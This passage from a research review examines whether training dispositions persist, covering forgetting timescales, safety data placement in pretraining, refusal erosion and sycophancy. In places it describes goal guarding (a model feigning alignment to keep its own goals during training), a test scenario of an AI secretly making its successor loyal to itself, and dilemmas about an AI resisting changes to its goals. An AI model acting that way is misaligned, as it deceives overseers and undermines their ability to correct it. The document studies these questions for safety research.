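A trace that survives for a while may still disappear later. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* describes two separate processes by which a model forgets. The researchers took a transformer that had learned an artificial grammar with four levels of rules and six ways to write out each symbol, then fine-tuned it on strings that used only three of the six.

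The model soon stopped producing the deleted forms. The lowest-level rules disappeared from its output first, and the time for level ℓ grew roughly as

time to suppress ∝ (number of forms kept)^(ℓ/2)

With three forms kept, the top level should take about five times as long as the bottom one.

But the model could still interpret the deleted forms when they appeared in its input. For a long time, replacing an allowed form with a deleted one of the same meaning barely changed the model's activations, and the model could still use the deleted forms to predict what came next. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

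The researchers argue that a consistent gradient causes the fast change and random noise in the updates causes the slow one. In the Adam optimiser, each update has a size of about η, the learning rate. If all updates point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, they partly cancel, and the distance is only about η√t. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore

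consistent gradient: t ∝ 1/η

random noise: t ∝ 1/η²

If the learning rate is cut to a tenth, suppression should take 10 times as long, and the internal representation should take 100 times as long to be lost. Both changes followed these patterns at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten.

In another test, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down a token once its score was far enough below the best one. The model's use of deleted forms then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. Pulling the weights back towards the values they had before fine-tuning delayed or prevented the decay, and strong weight decay sped it up.

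The same sequence occurred in a model with about 34 million parameters trained on a mixture of English and French sentences. When fine-tuning continued on English alone, the model almost stopped writing French well before step 100. Returning French to the training data at step 100 restored the ability almost immediately. From step 1,000 onwards, relearning took nearly as long as it did for a model that had never seen French, so by this measure French was almost erased. In larger models for writing code, only some cases showed the same gap between when a model stopped producing something and when it lost the ability to relearn it quickly.

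The speech models kept their savings through a full run on the second language, so the two experiments seem to disagree. The results may differ partly in degree, since a 14% saving is modest and "nearly as long" could also describe a small saving. The models, data and learning rates also differed. Whether an old ability seems suppressed or erased can depend on how long after the switch someone tests it.

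### Different histories with the same accuracy

Two networks may also keep different internal structures after long training on identical data. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested this with pairs of small image networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks in each pair began with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with identical batches.

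In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other while both were at least 97%, but their activations still differed. The average difference was 0.139 on a scale where zero means that two networks arrange the images in the same way. In a longer experiment with five pairs, it was 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates.

The experiment has no control pair of networks that learned the digits in the same order but with different batches. Small differences in weights can grow during training whatever caused them, and the score rose on average between 10,000 and 50,000 updates. The result shows that the networks did not converge toward each other, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the order of the digits.

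### Whether later computation protects low layers

Plantinga and colleagues suggest that low layers keep early structure because changing how they represent sound would force every later layer to adjust. A high layer has little above it, so training can change it more freely. This explanation would fit the concentration of bigram subnetworks in the first MLP layer, as well as the critical learning periods that Achille and colleagues found with blurred images.

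The layer swap shows where the useful trace is, but not why it is there. French training may have changed those layers little because German and French share many acoustic features. In the grammar experiments, representations lasted because the average gradient neither protected nor removed them, whether or not anything depended on them. However, noise alone should continue to erode a trace, but the speech models' similarity to German levelled off after about 15,000 updates on French. This suggests that something protected the trace, unless the decay was too slow to see.

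In three of the four language pairs, the trace was largest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and slightly smaller after 8,400. This is harder to explain by the upper layers' dependence on the lower ones, because longer training on the first language should give that dependence more time to develop.

The grammar study also found no evidence that low-level knowledge lasts longest. Representations at the three levels tested began to decay at about the same time. After the longest fine-tuning, only the top-level rules were still faster to relearn than to learn from random weights. The bottom-level rules are a poor test of faster relearning, though, because a new model learns them in very few steps. The levels of a grammar also need not correspond to the layers of a network.

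Results from other networks show that low layers do not always persist. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) reports that in a vision transformer trained on abstract sequences before images, the useful information was almost entirely in the late layers. In the image-label network of Singh and colleagues, training repurposed the first layer and kept the second.

The type of component can matter as much as its depth. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), resetting the attention weights after training on automata harmed later language learning most. Keeping the MLP weights made results on web text worse, perhaps because those weights stored statistics of the automata. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also found that attention layers usually carried the useful information. In one case, transferring only those layers gave accuracy 80 percentage points higher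 than transferring the whole model. For a task of adding reversed numbers, however, the MLP layers were more useful.

A simpler explanation, that early structure survives where it still helps the model with the new data, covers more of these cases. Two spoken languages share sounds, which a speech model processes in its lowest layers. Brackets and English share no vocabulary, but finding a particular earlier token helps a model predict both, and attention can do this.

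Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by switching a model to data with the same high-level structure but different low-level features, such as the same language with its sounds systematically altered. If dependence protects low layers, those layers should keep traces of the old sounds even though the new data no longer contain them. If usefulness matters instead, the traces should be mainly in the higher layers.

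## Whether behaviour shaped early in training lasts

A disposition is a tendency that appears across many situations, such as refusing harmful requests or giving in to a user who disagrees. Developers shape a model's dispositions mostly in post-training, the shorter period after pretraining in which the model learns to act as an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Preference optimisation then trains the model on pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more likely, and some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. If early dispositions last, developers should perhaps start shaping them during pretraining. Otherwise, good behaviour early in training is little reason for confidence in the finished model.

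### The lock-in and replacement arguments

Training is path-dependent if the finished model depends on the order of its training as well as on the data and the objective. The lock-in argument is that if dispositions form early and later learning builds on them, changing them would disrupt much of what the model learned afterwards, so training tends to leave them in place. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) use a version of this argument in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* as a reason to introduce values at the start of pretraining.

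Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, suggests how lock-in could happen in reinforcement learning. In this theory, values are many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain situations. Training strengthens the shards that led to reward, but existing shards also affect what the system does, and so which actions training can reward. A model that already tends to be honest mostly produces honest answers, so honesty gets most of the reinforcement.

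A more worrying kind of lock-in can happen only if a model recognises when it is being trained. Such a model might pretend to share its developers' goals so that training does not change its own, which researchers call goal guarding. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suggest but do not test the idea that a model might be less likely to do this if its values are already close to the intended ones when post-training starts.

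Training selects for low loss or high reward, and a model finds better ways to achieve these as it becomes more capable. According to the replacement argument, when a new mechanism conflicts with an early disposition, training favours the new one, and nothing preserves the old one unless it still helps. In the extreme case, training is not path-dependent, so models that start out different end up the same.

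The two arguments make different predictions:

| Question | Lock-in | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same data have a more lasting effect if it comes earlier? | Yes | No |
| Do models that began differently stay different after identical later training? | Yes | Less and less |
| Which checkpoints best predict the finished model's behaviour? | Even early ones | Recent ones |

Lock-in is not necessarily good news, since it would preserve bad dispositions as well as good ones.

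Testing these predictions requires separating the effect of when a model sees safety data from the effects of how much it sees and how recently. A model trained on safety data throughout pretraining sees it early, but also sees more of it than a model that starts halfway, and is still training on it when pretraining ends.

### Starting safety data partway through pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models began using safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and until then trained only on safe text. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout. The safety data came from harmful web text, which the researchers changed in three ways:

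- they rewrote passages to explain why the behaviour described was unsafe
- they turned the most harmful passages into requests followed by refusals
- they inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text.

SafeBeam uses the marker to generate text more safely. It keeps ten possible continuations at a time and discards the half most likely to produce the marker next. The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests under SafeBeam and under ordinary sampling. They tested the models before any post-training (the base models), after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after one pass through a set of school mathematics problems. Training on such problems is benign fine-tuning, which contains nothing harmful but can still weaken refusals.

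| Model tested | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model that had trained only on safe text was the least safe. The model whose intervention began 60% of the way through pretraining did well at first but lost its advantage after the mathematics training, so a late intervention can look as good as an earlier one until the model is trained further. Starting at 0% was not always best with SafeBeam, either. When the researchers optimised extra text to break each model's refusals, the models with interventions starting at 20% and 60% resisted best.

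Linear probes separated safe from harmful text most accurately in models that had trained on the safety data from the start, especially when the data included markers. That may be why SafeBeam worked well in those models, since it depends on a reliable link between the marker and harmful content. For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data might interfere with basic learning if it comes too early, and that a model with stable representations of language can integrate it more deeply. If so, safety training would build on earlier general learning and would work best if it began after the very start of training. Starting earlier did no obvious harm to general ability, with average scores on seven benchmarks of 37.2% for the 0% start, 36.7% for 20% and 35.6% for 60%.

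The amount of safety data also differed, since the three models had 600 billion, 480 billion and 240 billion tokens of training left when the safety data were introduced. Sam and colleagues argue that amount cannot explain everything, because more safety data did not consistently make models safer. But a moderate amount might work best, which would also produce that pattern. All three models also continued with safety data until the end of pretraining, so the experiment does not test whether early safety training lasts once the data stop.

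### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

Tice and colleagues studied what models learn from text about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. They also trained some models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI system in a high-stakes situation chose either an aligned or a misaligned action.

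The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of these questions, and the table gives the share of misaligned choices on that group:

| Synthetic documents | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
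|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AI, final 1 billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned AI, final 1 billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

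In the base models, the synthetic documents had the largest effect when they were introduced latest in training, even though models trained on them throughout saw 11 times as many synthetic tokens. This suggests that late placement has more influence than early placement.

All the models then had the same post-training, on about 4 billion tokens of conversations and roughly 260,000 pairs of answers. The model that had read about aligned AI throughout training now did best, but by only 2 percentage points over the one that had read about it at the very end. When the instructions also described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the two made misaligned choices at almost the same rate (9.3% and 9.4%). Reading the documents earlier may have made the effect more durable, since misaligned choices rose by only 4 points during post-training in the model that read them throughout, compared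 with about 14 in the other. But the model that read them throughout also read more of them, which could also explain the difference.

The results for documents about misaligned AI are harder to reconcile with lock-in. The model that read these documents throughout training ended up choosing misaligned actions less often than the model that read none. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a lot of early experience of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which would make the behaviour easier for post-training to target. Documents that came only late in training did leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

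The differences between models also lasted through benign fine-tuning on about 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions. The post-trained models did not return to their pretrained tendencies, although earlier research had predicted that further training would make them do so. However, training on text about aligned AI did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misaligned much more broadly.

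The improvement extended to the 1,503 questions whose scenarios the synthetic documents did not cover. On these questions, including documents about aligned AI throughout training reduced misaligned choices after post-training from 29.2% to 9.6%. But the researchers trained only one model for each condition, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Training on stories about virtuous AI characters instead had much less effect, so the documents may have worked largely because they resembled the test.

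### Alignment data from the first token

Minder and colleagues matched the amount of alignment data more closely. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty and privacy, and had another language model write short first-person comments applying it to the pretraining text. They inserted these comments partway through about 10% of documents. By token count, half of these documents were flagged as harmful and half as benign. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training mixture. Each comment began after a special marker, which was later used at the start of the assistant's answers.

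Some models trained on the comments throughout pretraining, some only in its final stage, some in both and some not at all. Every model then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant expressed the constitution's values. The researchers measured how often each model chose a risky action in moral dilemmas, how well it followed the constitution and how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests.

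The models that had seen the comments throughout did better on the first two tests than those that had seen them only at the end, and this advantage was greater in larger models with more training:

| Advantage of comments throughout over comments at the end | 1.7B model, 100 billion tokens | 3B model, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in moral dilemmas | About 4 points fewer | About 19 points fewer |
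| Hard questions about the constitution | About 7 points better | About 14 points better |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | No advantage | No advantage |

This is the best evidence in these studies that early placement matters, but the effect depended on later training. Before post-training, the 3-billion-parameter model with comments throughout made only 2.8 points fewer risky choices than the model with none, but afterwards it made 18.2 points fewer. Most of this increase disappeared when the researchers replaced the post-training answers with ordinary ones that did not express the constitution's values. Minder and colleagues conclude that pretraining had taught the model a character with these values, and that post-training had to connect that character to the assistant.

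Within pretraining, the effect of later data also depended on what the model had seen earlier. Adding the comments again in the final stage reduced risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9% in the model that had seen them throughout, but had little effect in the model that had not. Later training seems to have built on the earlier comments, although the first model had also seen twice as many.

In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with comments throughout pretraining still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles, while the model with no comments never cited it. The assistant had therefore kept some values from pretraining without any direct example in post-training.

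The models with comments throughout also kept their lead on the dilemmas and the constitution after training on 60,000 chemistry examples, although every model got worse. Refusals were more fragile. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry training kept the rate at about 2%, but this doesn't show whether training without them had erased the refusals or only suppressed them, as fine-tuning can do at first.

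Even with the amounts matched, the late comments came in a concentrated stage while the learning rate was falling to zero, whereas most of the comments spread through training came at the full rate. This complicates the result, because Pawlak's experiments showed that a falling learning rate can account for much of the apparent disadvantage of late training. The comments in the "throughout" condition also continued to the end, so the comparison didn't separate the effect of early placement from that of repeated practice. Training a model on the same comments only in the first half of pretraining would be a better test of lock-in.

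The early comments did not improve every disposition. In dilemmas about whether an AI system should resist changes to its behaviour or goals, the model with no comments made the fewest risky choices. The study had only one run of each 3-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

### When safety text has to come last

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that the last data in pretraining can have effects that are not visible at first. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B from about 49 billion tokens into training and trained six copies for another 500 million tokens, each on a different type of text. One used ordinary web text, and another used safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of them. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse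 harmful requests.

At that point the copies behaved almost identically. Next came preference optimisation on 60,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers measured

refusal erosion = refusal rate before preference optimisation − refusal rate after it

Erosion averaged 32.2 percentage points for the web-text copy and 24.0 points for the safety-text copy over three repetitions of post-training. When reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task replaced preference optimisation, both copies learned the task equally well, but the safety-text copy lost far less of its refusal.

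This supports part of the lock-in argument, since earlier training changed how the model responded to later training even though its behaviour looked the same in between. But when Lu and colleagues trained two copies on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, only the copy that received the safety text second was protected, so early placement did not help. The protection also nearly disappeared when the final 500 million tokens amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of the pretraining before them. A small amount of safety text at the end of a very long run may therefore do little.

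### Which questions a model gives way on

These experiments changed the training data. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, instead tracked how sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who gives no new evidence, developed without such changes. They tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 series of open models.

Each test began with a short moral account, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. For each account,

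capitulation = chance of changing the verdict after disagreement − chance of changing it after a neutral remark

The average over 240 accounts measures how much a model gives way overall, but not on which accounts, so two models with the same average could have very different weaknesses.

In most of the series, sycophancy was present before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, average capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when midtraining introduced data containing instructions. In Apertus v1 8B, capitulation stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Post-training raised sycophancy in some models and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11 in either direction.

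The pattern across individual accounts had a different history. Huang and Cai used each earlier checkpoint to predict which accounts the finished model would give way on. To avoid counting accounts on which the model changes its mind without any pressure, they first made a prediction from the checkpoint's unpressured answers, then measured how much better it became when they added the checkpoint's pattern of capitulation:

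share of error removed = 1 − error using both / error using unpressured answers only

A score of 1 means that the checkpoint's pattern removes all the remaining error, and 0 means that it doesn't help. OLMo-3 7B has two main finished versions, Instruct and Think, and the scores rose sharply during the post-training of each:

| Checkpoint | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
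| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The pattern of capitulation in OLMo-3 7B never settled during pretraining. Even neighbouring checkpoints had little in common beyond their unpressured answers. Post-training then formed a pattern that mostly lasted through the remaining steps.

Models with the same base could therefore end up with different weaknesses. Hermes-3 and Meta's assistant both started from Llama-3.1 8B, but on the peanut account, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant.

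Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning were an exception. The base model's pattern scored between 0.33 and 0.94 in predicting five such versions of OLMo-3 7B. This may be because this kind of reinforcement learning changes a model less. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research showing that a model trained on its own answers tends to stay close to the base model's behaviour.

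This is good evidence against lock-in for the pattern of capitulation, at least when post-training includes supervised fine-tuning. It does not rule out all inheritance, because the score would miss a tendency that also affects unpressured answers, and Huang and Cai found some extra information about the finished pattern in the base model's activations. They also describe earlier research in which directions for character traits, including sycophancy, formed early in pretraining and could still steer post-trained models. So an early internal structure may last without determining when the finished model uses it.

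### Separating early placement from amount and recency

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* also cites evidence that post-training has more difficulty removing behaviour learned in pretraining than the reverse. This could be an effect of early placement, but pretraining also involves far more data and a wider range of contexts. The timing experiments differ in how well they separate these explanations:

| Study | Conditions compared | Same amount of alignment data? | Did the data stop early in any condition? |
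|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | Start at 0%, 20% or 60% | No | No |
| Tice and colleagues | Throughout or near the end | No | No |
| Minder and colleagues | Throughout or at the end | Yes | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Safety text before or after web text | Yes | Yes, but only by 500 million tokens |

None of these studies gives a model alignment data early, withholds it for most of pretraining, and then compares that model with one given the same data at the end. This comparison would distinguish lock-in from replacement most clearly. The speech models that kept traces of German had a similar training history, but German no longer showed in their output. An alignment disposition that lasted only in this way would be of little use, because it would never affect what the model does.

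The evidence that longer training on a behaviour makes it last is stronger than the evidence that starting early does. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares models trained to write safety reflections during both pretraining and post-training with models trained to do so only in post-training. With further fine-tuning, the models trained only in post-training soon stopped producing the reflections, while those trained in both stages kept the behaviour longer. The models trained in both stages also recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the others. But they had more training on reflections, in more varied contexts, so an early start may not have been necessary.

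How long a disposition lasts also depends on what the later training rewards. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that had safety training followed by training to be helpful, and measured

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

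A value of 1 means the second stage left safety unchanged, and 0 means it reversed the whole gain. Most of the gain persisted for every model tested. A penalty that kept each stage close to its starting model might partly explain this, but the first stage had the same penalty and changed the models much more. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, preference optimisation removed a large share of refusals even from the better-protected copy. Safety training done first can therefore last or fade within post-training, depending on how much the next stage conflicts with it.

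Refusals seem more likely to have been replaced, since they weakened after chemistry training whether the alignment data had come early or late. Early training had a more lasting influence on choices in moral dilemmas, perhaps because the chemistry data did not reward different choices. If a later stage did reward them, adding more examples of the original behaviour might not bring it back, as with the pronoun rule that could not be restored on web text.

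### Why token statistics are a poor guide to dispositions

Early token statistics leave clear traces in finished models, but almost every document trains the model on them. Few documents show an assistant refusing a request, and post-training targets refusals directly, while it changes the frequencies of most word pairs only incidentally.

Text also determines word frequencies much more precisely than it determines values. In a given body of text, there is one correct probability that "cent" follows "per". The same text contains people who are honest, cruel, cautious and reckless, and a model has to predict all of them. According to the persona selection model, an account that Minder and colleagues draw on, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training then forms the assistant from some of them. An early disposition could therefore survive in full as one character's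 behaviour while the assistant behaves differently. A bigram prediction can also survive after it stops determining the output, but the model can use it without adopting a different character.

A disposition is also harder to track. A bigram test measures the same thing at every checkpoint, but asking a model what it would do measures something different before and after post-training, because a base model has no settled role as an assistant. A single disposition may also depend on several mechanisms, and some may survive changes that remove others. When Minder and colleagues removed the activation direction most associated with refusal, their models became much easier to jailbreak, but those trained with comments throughout pretraining kept most of their advantage in the moral dilemmas.

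The replacement argument is mainly about capable systems that find new ways to get reward, and these experiments hardly test it. The models in the timing experiments had only 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, and the tests mostly involved refusing harmful requests or choosing between written options. The models had little opportunity to learn that deception or seeking power would help them. Minder and colleagues note that some developers now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and say they do not know whether the values they introduced would survive it. A model might also come to protect a disposition deliberately, which is called goal guarding, but it has no reason to protect a word frequency.
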